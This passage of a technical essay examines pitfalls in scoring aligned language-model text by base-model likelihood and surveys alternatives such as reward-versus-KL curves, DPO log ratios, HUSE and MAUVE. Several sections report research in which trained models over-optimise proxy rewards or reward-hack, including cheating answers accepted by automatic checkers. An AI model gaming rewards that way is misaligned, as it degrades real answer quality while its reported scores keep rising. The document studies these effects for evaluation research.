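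| Confederacy | 5 stories | 60 | creative writing students |
| HANNA | 96 stories | 960 | crowd workers |

TTCW comes closest to what the test needs. It has one human story and three AI stories for each prompt, and three experts judged every story against 14 criteria. The human stories tended to be less predictable, and the experts preferred an AI story only 2% of the time. This is the opposite of the result in Nik Khah and Bahreini's eight pairs, and it shows that expert readers can strongly prefer less predictable text when it is good.

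But the collection isn't enough for the whole test. It has only 36 pairs of a human and an AI story, across 12 prompts, and the experts' preferences were so one-sided that few pairs could count as equal. Predictability is also tied to authorship, since professionals wrote the human stories and older chatbots wrote the rest. Marco and colleagues measured predictability as total log-likelihood under an instruction-tuned model, so someone would first have to rescore the stories per token under a base model. The other collections also have problems. For example, Pron wrote in Spanish while half of GPT-4's synopses are in English, and Confederacy has only five human stories, all written for the same prompt.

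The choice of raters would affect the answer. Marco and colleagues modelled each reader's preferences from features of the texts and found two groups. Most experts cared about themes, emotional range and varied style, while most lay readers cared more about readability and rich language. One group could therefore rate a story equal to its partner while the other rates it worse.

Larger collections exist, but they lack expert ratings of each story. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) sorts stories into broad tiers, from the *New Yorker* down to an amateur website, but a story's tier is only weak evidence of its own quality. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,480 comparisons in which people chose between two stories from Reddit. Of the judges tested without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with people 73% of the time.

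Those comparisons could partly test whether the judge favors predictable text more than readers do. One could score the stories with a base model, then calculate the judge's agreement with readers separately for pairs in which readers chose the likelier story and pairs in which they chose the less likely one. Suppose readers chose each kind equally often, and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time in the first group and 66% in the second. The judge would then be picking the likelier story 57% of the time, against 50% for readers. Experts would still need to rate the same stories to show whether the readers' own choices followed quality.

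## What errors enter when the score is computed?

Any such test must compute a likelihood for every story, which involves choices about length, context, formatting and the scoring model. Different choices can reverse the ranking of the same texts.

### Length

Suppose an aligned model gives two answers to the question about the wine stain, and the base model scores both.

| Answer | Tokens | Total surprise (nats) | Surprise per token (nats) |
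|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence about blotting | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Four sentences about blotting, rinsing and washing | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |

The short answer is likelier by the total, and the long one is likelier per token. Neither ranking shows which advice is better.

The total favours short answers because nearly every extra token adds to it. The average avoids this, but a serious fault can barely change it. If a 300-token answer averages 0.8 nats per token, replacing one 12-token sentence with an absurd one that averages 4 nats per token raises the answer's average only from 0.80 to 0.93. The total rises by 38 nats, but 48 more ordinary tokens would raise it by the same amount.

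A researcher can keep the log-probability of every token and report the most surprising sentence alongside the average. This catches strange wording but can miss errors in logic. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the sentences that broke a story's logic were mostly not the surprising ones. Veličković and colleagues point to LongPPL, a variant of perplexity that averages over far fewer tokens, so faults might not get averaged out. They don't think it would solve everything, because perplexity also depends on how confident the model is.

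Even the average likelihood per token depends on length. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Longer passages had lower perplexities, which were fairly stable above 100 tokens. Some of the short passages are probably section headings, which the dataset stores as separate lines, so the comparison overstates the effect of length.

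One of their examples avoids that problem by using the same two sentences about the emperor Nero throughout. The sentences had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 when scored separately, but a perplexity of only 60.6 when joined. Given the sentences' lengths, the second sentence's perplexity must have fallen to about 40 once the first had introduced the subject.

Dividing by the number of tokens can also overcorrect for length. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tested whether models prefer the right verb form and reports that, after early training, singular verbs split into two tokens always had a higher average log-probability than their one-token plurals. The second half of a word is easy to predict from the first. If the halves have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9, the word's average surprisal is 2.4 nats per token. A one-token word with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal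 of 3.0 nats, so it scores as less likely even though it is more than five times as probable.

The choice of length correction may matter little for single sentences. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) found that taking token counts into account improved predictions of which sentence people would choose by about 1% on average. No formula is reliable for answers of very different lengths, so it is better to compare answers of similar length. The story study paired two stories only if the longer was at most 1.25 times as long as the shorter.

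### Context

Scoring a response without its prompt raises its surprisal per token, especially if the response is short. In the same study, an OLMo-2 model's one-word story, "Silence", had a surprisal of 6.2 nats per token when scored this way. The first tokens have high surprisal because no earlier text indicates the subject. If this adds 8 nats in total, it adds 2 nats per token to a four-token story but only 0.04 to a 200-token one.

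To correct for this, the researchers put the writing prompt in front of each story, exactly as the writer saw it, and averaged only over the story's tokens. Before rescoring, they recorded the change and two predictions about its effect, and both predictions held. Length still has some effect on the score, because later tokens have more context than earlier ones.

Conditioning on the prompt also makes the score depend on whether the response is relevant. Without the prompt, a fluent answer to a different question could score just as well. But conditioning on it lets a model improve its score by copying from the prompt. Suppose a 40-token answer averages 1.5 nats per token, and the model adds a 20-token restatement of the question at 0.1 nats per token. The average falls to 1.03, although the restatement tells the user nothing new. Measuring how much each answer overlaps with its prompt would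 reveal this copying.

### Format

Chat assistants receive conversations in a chat template, which separates the turns with special tokens, such as one that marks the start of the user's turn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with a base model, which continues the text it receives. Templates can also add text that the user never typed. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) prints a Llama 3.1 template that includes the current date and a Qwen2.5 template that names the company that created the model.

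A base model may have seen few or no chat markers, such as the one that ends a turn, during pretraining. If it gives the end-of-turn marker a probability of one in a million, that token adds 13.8 nats to the answer's total negative log-likelihood. Including it would raise the average per token from 1.00 to 1.61 nats for a 20-token answer, but only from 1.00 to 1.04 for a 300-token answer.

The score should therefore cover only the text of the answer, after a plain frame such as "Question" and "Answer". *LLM DNA* (2025), which infers how models are related from their outputs, offers some indirect support for this. Its accuracy improved by 1% to 3% when chat models received raw prompts instead of templates. However, a plain frame gives the base model a different context from the one in which the aligned model wrote, so more than one frame is worth trying.

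Even after the template is removed, the output keeps the assistant's style. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had aligned models answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of tokens first and another 14.5% second or third. The rest were often greetings, apologies, words that open a list, or words such as "However". The two models differed most early in the answer.

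Unlikely opening tokens raise the average negative log-likelihood of a short refusal more than that of a long answer. Suppose the first three tokens of a response each have a negative log-likelihood of 4 nats and the rest have 0.3. A 12-token refusal then averages 1.23 nats per token, while a 300-token answer averages 0.34. A model that refuses more often after alignment can therefore seem to write less likely text, even if its other answers haven't changed. Reporting refusals separately prevents this error.

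A base model can also give an opening a low probability without giving any other opening a much higher one. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, found that base models are least certain at the positions where aligned models' predictions differ from theirs. When the Llama 2 70B base model gave its most likely token a probability below 0.1 on school mathematics problems, the aligned model's most likely token was different more than 90% of the time. If a base model splits its probability equally among 20 openings, each has a surprise of about 3 nats, including whichever one the base model would have generated itself. Comparing the surprise at each position with the base model's entropy there would show whether the token was unusual or many tokens were plausible.

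Some unlikely tokens reflect more than style, though. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' analysis on models trained for reasoning. The tokens that shifted after reinforcement learning were closely tied to calculation, keeping track of constraints and making decisions. Leaving them out of the score would leave out part of what the models learned in training.

Lin and colleagues got base models to answer like assistants by giving them a system prompt and as few as three fixed example exchanges. Putting the same context before an answer when scoring it could reduce how much an assistant's style lowers the score. But their examples begin by affirming the user's question, list points in detail and end with a summary, so scores computed with these examples would probably favour answers with that structure.

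Bold text, headings and bullet points can also affect likelihood, and so can stripping them out. When Wang and colleagues deleted only the last punctuation mark from each passage, average perplexity rose by 65%. The safest check is to score both the original and the stripped text, and to treat any change in ranking between them as an effect of formatting.

### The scoring model

"Likelihood under the base model" leaves open which base model. The choice should follow from the question.

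| Question | Model that should score the text |
|---|---|
| How likely was this output before alignment? | The aligned model's own raw base model |
| How does this output count towards the KL penalty? | The reference model that training actually used |
| Is this text predictable to a model that didn't help write it? | A base model from another family |

A reference model fine-tuned on demonstrations that include refusals will assign a high likelihood to a refusal's wording, while the raw base model may not, so the two models' scores for the same refusal can differ sharply.

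Scoring with the raw base model also gives the base model's outputs an advantage when a study compares them with aligned outputs. A scorer's average surprise on a model's samples is that model's entropy plus the KL divergence from the model to the scorer, so no other scorer can give the samples a higher average log-likelihood than the model that generated them. This advantage is appropriate for measuring how far alignment moved the model, but not for judging whether aligned text is more predictable in general.

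In the story study, this affected the estimates for judges. When Zephyr's final judge was asked to pick the more creative story, its preference for the less predictable one was estimated at 12 percentage points per nat if surprise was measured with the base model from the writers' family, which had written some of the stories. The estimate fell to 2.9 points with the base model from the judge's family, which had written none of them.

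Different scoring models often rank texts similarly when the texts differ widely. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) compared four models, from GPT-2 Medium to Llama 3.1 8B, on the same human and machine texts. Every pair of models ranked the texts similarly, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.94. But such a mixed collection contains large differences that any competent model can detect. The models could agree much less when ranking five good answers to one question.

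When two scorers split text into different tokens, their averages per token aren't comparable. Suppose a 500-byte answer is 125 tokens for one model, at 1.0 nats each, and 100 tokens for another, at 1.2 nats each. The second model looks more surprised, yet its total is lower, at 120 nats against 125. *TokEval* (2026) gives the usual correction:

bits per byte = total surprise in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

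The two scores become 0.36 and 0.35. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) recommends dividing by bytes for the same reason when comparing KL divergences between models with different tokenizers.

### Many ways to say the same thing

A language model assigns probabilities to strings rather than ideas. When an idea can be phrased in many ways, its probability is split among them, so each phrasing can look unlikely even if the idea is not. This happened with the ten correct solutions that were each less probable than a single wrong one.

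Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this problem and studied it with multiple-choice questions. In one, the task is to choose the more plausible reason that a bar closed. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the second was roughly 55 times less probable, though it explains the closure just as well. When the researchers instead measured the likelihood of the bar closing given each reason, both versions scored about −12.

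Their correction subtracts how likely the answer would be after a short neutral phrase:

corrected score = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | neutral phrase)

In the bar example, the neutral phrase is just "because". An unusual wording is then unlikely in both terms, so much of its effect on the score cancels out. The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly under three scoring rules.

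| Test | Total log-likelihood | Average per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Each rule wins on one test by 6 to 20 points, with the model and questions unchanged. Holtzman and colleagues think this depends on how the wrong options differ from the right ones. Many wrong options in HellaSwag are strange in themselves, so correcting for their low likelihood discards useful information. Many answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which favours the raw total.

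Competing phrasings of an answer don't always change which option scores highest, and Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when they can't in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. If the two leading options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other strings, so the second option would reach only 0.45 even if all of those strings were paraphrases of it. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competing phrasings could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' predictions. For models that benefited from seeing the options, the correction by Holtzman and colleagues generally reduced accuracy.

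That reassurance doesn't extend to open-ended answers. With no list of options, almost all the probability belongs to strings other than the one a researcher is scoring. The researcher can sample many answers and measure the share that express the same idea, but Wiegreffe and colleagues note that such estimates are noisy. Without sampling, the score supports conclusions only about the answer's wording. The corrected score isn't a direct substitute either, because it measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, not how likely the answer is.

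### Analysing the scores

Correct scores can lead to a wrong conclusion if a study pools different kinds of prompts. Suppose two answers to a factual question have surprises of 0.3 and 0.5 nats per token and ratings of 4.6 and 4.8, while two stories written for another prompt have surprises of 1.4 and 1.6 and ratings of 3.4 and 3.6. Within each prompt, readers prefer the more surprising text, but across all four texts the correlation between surprise and rating is −0.94. This is another case of Simpson's paradox.

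Standardising scores within each prompt removes these differences. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) did this for 24,248 prompts when studying which rejected answers are most useful for preference training. The more likely a source's rejected answers were under the reference model, the worse the models trained on them tended to perform. This association remained after standardisation and when each source was left out in turn.

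Responses to the same prompt also aren't independent. If scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 200 stories from ten prompts, with 20 stories each, carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. The story study therefore calculated its uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

Choosing extreme pairs adds a further error, because the widest gaps are partly noise. The story study's pairs differed by 0.260 nats per token on the half of the tokens used to select them but by only 0.176 on the other half, so about a third of the gap came from the selection. Measuring the gap on separate tokens was an imperfect safeguard. In tests on artificial data with no real gaps, the procedure still detected a gap in 9 of 150 trials, more than twice the rate it should have.

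Averaging perplexities across texts can also mislead, because perplexity is an exponential and a few extreme texts can dominate the average. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last token of every passage once, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 235, even though perplexity rose in 70% of the passages. Averaging the surprise in nats, or reporting the median perplexity, makes such a reversal less likely. A study should also check that the likelihood isn't part of both variables in a correlation, as it is when the reward is a log ratio.

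### A protocol

1. State the question and choose the scoring model that fits it. Check which model wrote each text.
2. Before computing any scores, write down the prompt frame, the rules for cleaning the text and the limit on differences in length.
3. Extract the plain text of each answer. Set aside refusals, empty answers and answers cut off before the end.
4. Put the prompt in front, score only the answer's tokens and save the log-probability of each one.
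5. Report the length, the total, the average per token and the most surprising sentence. Use bits per byte to compare scorers with different tokenizers.
6. Compare answers to the same prompt at similar lengths, and resample whole prompts to estimate the uncertainty. If the study selects extreme pairs, measure their gap on tokens that played no part in the selection.
7. Repeat the analysis with a second prompt frame, a second scoring model and the formatting removed. If the ranking changes, report which choice changed it.
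8. Read the texts with the highest and lowest scores before interpreting either as good or bad.

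## Which other measures could take its place or stand beside it?

Even a carefully computed prior likelihood measures only how predictable a text is to a base model. It can't show when training has gone too far, which of two answers people would choose, or whether a model's answers as a group resemble human ones. Other measures address each of these questions more directly.

### Reward against distance from the reference model

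A reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, so training against it for long enough can produce answers that score higher but are worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the point at which further training makes answers worse. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

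They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The proxy reward kept rising in both cases, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

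The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how soon the decline begins. Both depend on the method and the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.25 in the first formula, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when the divergence is 4 nats and returns to zero at 16 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches 4 nats when n is about 150. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

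Prior likelihood can't replace KL on the horizontal axis because it doesn't account for the loss of entropy. The starting model in these experiments was GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the curves describe distance from that fine-tuned model rather than from the raw base model.

KL has a limitation too, because it doesn't distinguish changes that affect quality from changes that don't. If a model learns to open every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference model uses once in 1,000 answers, the divergence is at least 6.9 nats. If it learns to give a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts instead of once in 10,000, that change alone adds only 0.04 nats. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and they conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare how far different methods have optimised.

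### Does KL still predict over-optimisation?

Later work mostly supports the curves within a single method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

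Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain part of how reward grows with KL divergence. Suppose the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n random answers is then about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and selecting it produces a KL divergence of roughly log n nats from the starting model. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence, the pattern that Korbak and colleagues couldn't explain with their Bayesian account. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can gain more than σ√(2K) with a KL divergence of K nats, if the starting model chooses among answers without regard to their reward.

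The amount of preference data also limits the gain. With M comparisons, the gain can't exceed roughly σ√(2 log M), however far the model moves. A KL budget much above log M therefore risks over-optimisation without offering any further gain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify only about doubling the budget.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. It does rule out growth in proportion to √M, which explained only 80.3%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human raters or with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

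Penalising KL may not prevent the decline, even though KL predicts it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved, and a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports something similar. Llama 3.1 8B was trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found about the same amount of reward hacking at every weight.

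*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward. The penalty can even be harmful. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic checker accepts some cheating answers along with the correct ones. The penalty pulls the model back towards the base model's mix of the two. In one setting, where training without a penalty was already suppressing the cheating, a penalty of 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

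Another option is to measure how far a response's internal features are from the average for the fine-tuned model's responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises this distance, giving more weight to differences in directions where those responses vary little. This method gives a distance for each response, whereas KL describes a whole distribution. However, an unusual response may still be good.

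These results are the best argument for keeping some measure of distance from the prior. The proxy reward keeps rising after the quality of the answers peaks, so a developer who watches only the proxy will get no warning. The developer can find the peak by having people rate a sample of answers at several KL distances.

### The log ratio as a judge of answers

DPO's implicit reward, the log ratio log q(y) − log p(y), can also rank answers, where q is the aligned model and p is the reference model. The ratio subtracts whatever made the answer likely or unlikely before training, while log q(y) alone still includes it.

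Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-likelihood 10 nats below that of the rejected one, and training narrows the gap by 4 nats. The log ratio is now higher for the preferred answer, but the aligned model still gives the rejected one a log-likelihood 6 nats higher. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. Chen and colleagues prove that it would have to fall below 0.31 before the preferred answer became the more likely one.

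Aligned models often still give the rejected response a higher likelihood than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues tested four aligned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, on human preferences from AlpacaFarm. The models gave the preferred response a higher likelihood per token in 53% to 54% of pairs, and a higher total likelihood in 40% to 42%. Chen and colleagues calculate that perfect training would usually have brought the figure for total likelihood to 93–99%, depending on the model.

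Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) compared the two scores in *RewardBench*, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They tested DPO models with the log ratio and then with the aligned model's likelihood alone, which they call the reference-free version. Accuracy was clearly lower without the reference model. One likely reason is that long answers and unusual wording lower the total likelihood under both models, so much of the effect cancels in the ratio. Many of the pairs contrast a correct answer with a flawed one, so the benchmark tests more than human taste.

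The log ratio inherits the quirks of the training data. *From Lists to Emojis* used Zephyr's log ratio to judge pairs of responses that were identical except for one feature of style, with 200 pairs per feature. An indifferent judge would choose each response half the time. Zephyr's ratio favoured the version with exclamation marks in 72% of pairs and the version with links in 58%, but the version with an affirmative tone in only 21%. (The paper names the same model as both aligned model and reference, which would make every log ratio zero, so one of the names is presumably a mistake.)

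A model's own log ratio also can't be used to grade that model. The average log ratio over the model's own outputs is its KL divergence from the reference model, so the score would always favour a model that had moved further, even towards nonsense. The log ratio makes more sense for ranking another model's answers. Computing it requires the exact reference model used in training, which developers don't always release.

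Raising the aligned model's likelihood of good answers doesn't reliably improve what it writes either. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods. During training, they tracked the likelihood each model gave to preferred answers from a held-out set. They also had each model answer 433 prompts and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other chat models.

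Models that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood did not consistently have a higher win probability, and the best results often came in the middle of the range. A curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. (The printed formula for win probability gives the competitor's chance of winning, but the discussion treats higher values as better, so the two rewards in the formula are probably swapped.) Models with higher likelihoods did better on factual questions, while those with somewhat lower likelihoods wrote more varied answers.

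This resembles the inverted U for GPT-2's text, but Shi and colleagues measured the trained model's likelihood of answers from a dataset, whereas prior likelihood is the base model's likelihood of the trained model's own answers. Their result is a reason to be wary of using likelihood as a training target, but it doesn't show where base-model scores should peak.

Chen and colleagues found a similar split when they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO. At first, the model got better at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones, and its own answers won more often when GPT-4 judged them. As its weights moved further from the reference model, the ranking kept improving but the win rate fell. A model can therefore get better at ranking the answers in a dataset while its own answers get worse.

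### Comparing a set of answers with human writing

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) proposes HUSE, a measure that combines likelihood with human ratings. It is based on how easily a classifier can tell a model's text from human text. The classifier uses two numbers for each text: the probability that the generating model assigns to it, adjusted for length, and people's average rating of how typical it is. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so the score is 0 if the classifier is always right and 1 if it can only guess and is wrong half the time.

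Two numbers are enough in principle, because the best possible classifier only compares a text's probability under the model with its probability among people. The human rating replaces the second probability, which nobody can compute.

Suppose people tell the four equally good coffee jokes in the same proportions as the base model (40%, 30%, 20% and 10%). One aligned model told only the first and third jokes, in proportions chosen to give it the same average surprise under the base model as a copy of the prior. The best classifier would attribute those two jokes to the model and the other two to people. It would misclassify 60% of the human jokes and none of the model's, an error rate of 30%. HUSE would therefore be 0.6 for this model and 1 for the copy. Neither prior likelihood nor people's ratings of individual jokes would show this difference.

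In experiments on summaries and casual dialogue, Hashimoto and colleagues found that HUSE detected a lack of diversity that human ratings alone missed. Lowering the sampling temperature improved the ratings but reduced the HUSE score.

HUSE is expensive because each text needs several human ratings, and it requires the generating model's probabilities, which many commercial developers hide. If the base model's probabilities were used instead, the argument that two numbers are enough would no longer hold. HUSE also gives higher scores to models whose text resembles human writing. If an assistant made fewer arithmetic mistakes than people do, a classifier could learn to recognise its text, and the assistant's score would fall.

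MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison without raters. It converts human and machine texts into embeddings, groups similar ones into clusters, and compares how each kind of text is spread over the clusters. The KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite if people use a cluster that the model never does, so MAUVE compares each distribution with mixtures of the two.

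If a model always tells the first coffee joke, for example, and each joke is its own cluster, the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's is infinite. The divergence from the human distribution to an equal mixture of the two is 0.19 nats, and from the model's distribution to the mixture it is 0.36 nats. MAUVE repeats the calculation with mixtures in other proportions, plots the results as a curve and uses the area under it as a score from 0 to 1. Higher scores mean a closer match.

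Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE agreed with human judgements of open-ended text from unaligned models. MAUVE compares whole sets of texts, so it can detect that a kind of story is missing but can't show which of two stories is better. It ignores differences within a cluster, so it may count a false answer the same as a true one on the same subject. Scores depend on the embeddings, the number of clusters and the sample size, and are comparable only when these match.

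The choice of human text matters even more for aligned models. An assistant's answers should differ from random web pages, so a low MAUVE score against web text would mostly reflect that difference. Good human answers to the same prompts would make a fairer comparison, but collecting them would take much of the human effort that MAUVE was meant to avoid.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

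Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 instead uses perplexity to track how capable base models are becoming. OpenAI published the log-perplexity (average surprise per token) of 13 models, measured on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki suggests common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

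Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which calls the loss an excellent research tool but points out that it describes the raw pretrained model and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability, according to Kaplan's figures as given in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In the same figures, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

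Kaplan also objects that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of the first problem, a very capable model that would predict ordinary text badly because it never uses the letter Z. They still think limiting perplexity would be worthwhile, though less so than other ways of pacing development.

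Neither side in this exchange is discussing the quality of aligned text. OpenAI compares different base models on the same text, so lower surprise means better prediction, including better prediction of the bugs in OpenAI's code. When a single base model scores an aligned model's answers, lower surprise means only that the text is more predictable.

Kaplan's figures are, if anything, a reason for caution about prior likelihood. Models with nearly equal loss before reinforcement learning can have very different abilities after it, so how well a base model predicts text is a poor guide to what later training added. The results of Zhang and colleagues hint that a stronger base model may give more informative scores, but this would need a direct test against ratings of aligned text.

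### The measures side by side

The table includes the direct diversity measures described earlier, such as the chance that two answers match.

| Measure | Quality | Diversity | Distance from the prior | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under the base model | Can flag garbled text; weak among fluent answers | Sets only an upper limit | Only in combination with entropy | Not needed |
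| Reward plotted against KL | Shows over-optimisation if the reward is checked independently | Not separately | Yes, from the chosen reference model | Needed for preference data and for checks |
| Log ratio of aligned to reference model | Ranks answers by the preferences learned in training, including their biases | No | Yes, when averaged over the aligned model's outputs | Needed for preference data |
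| Aligned model's own likelihood | Weak | No, unless averaged over its own outputs to give entropy | No | Not needed |
| HUSE | Resemblance to human text, as raters see it | Yes | No | Several ratings per text |
| MAUVE | Resemblance to human text, as embeddings capture it | Yes, across clusters | No | None, but needs human-written text |
| Loss on unseen text | Measures the base model's capability, not the quality of outputs | No | No | Not needed |
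| Direct diversity measures | No, unless combined with a quality check | Yes | Only if the base model is measured too | Not needed |
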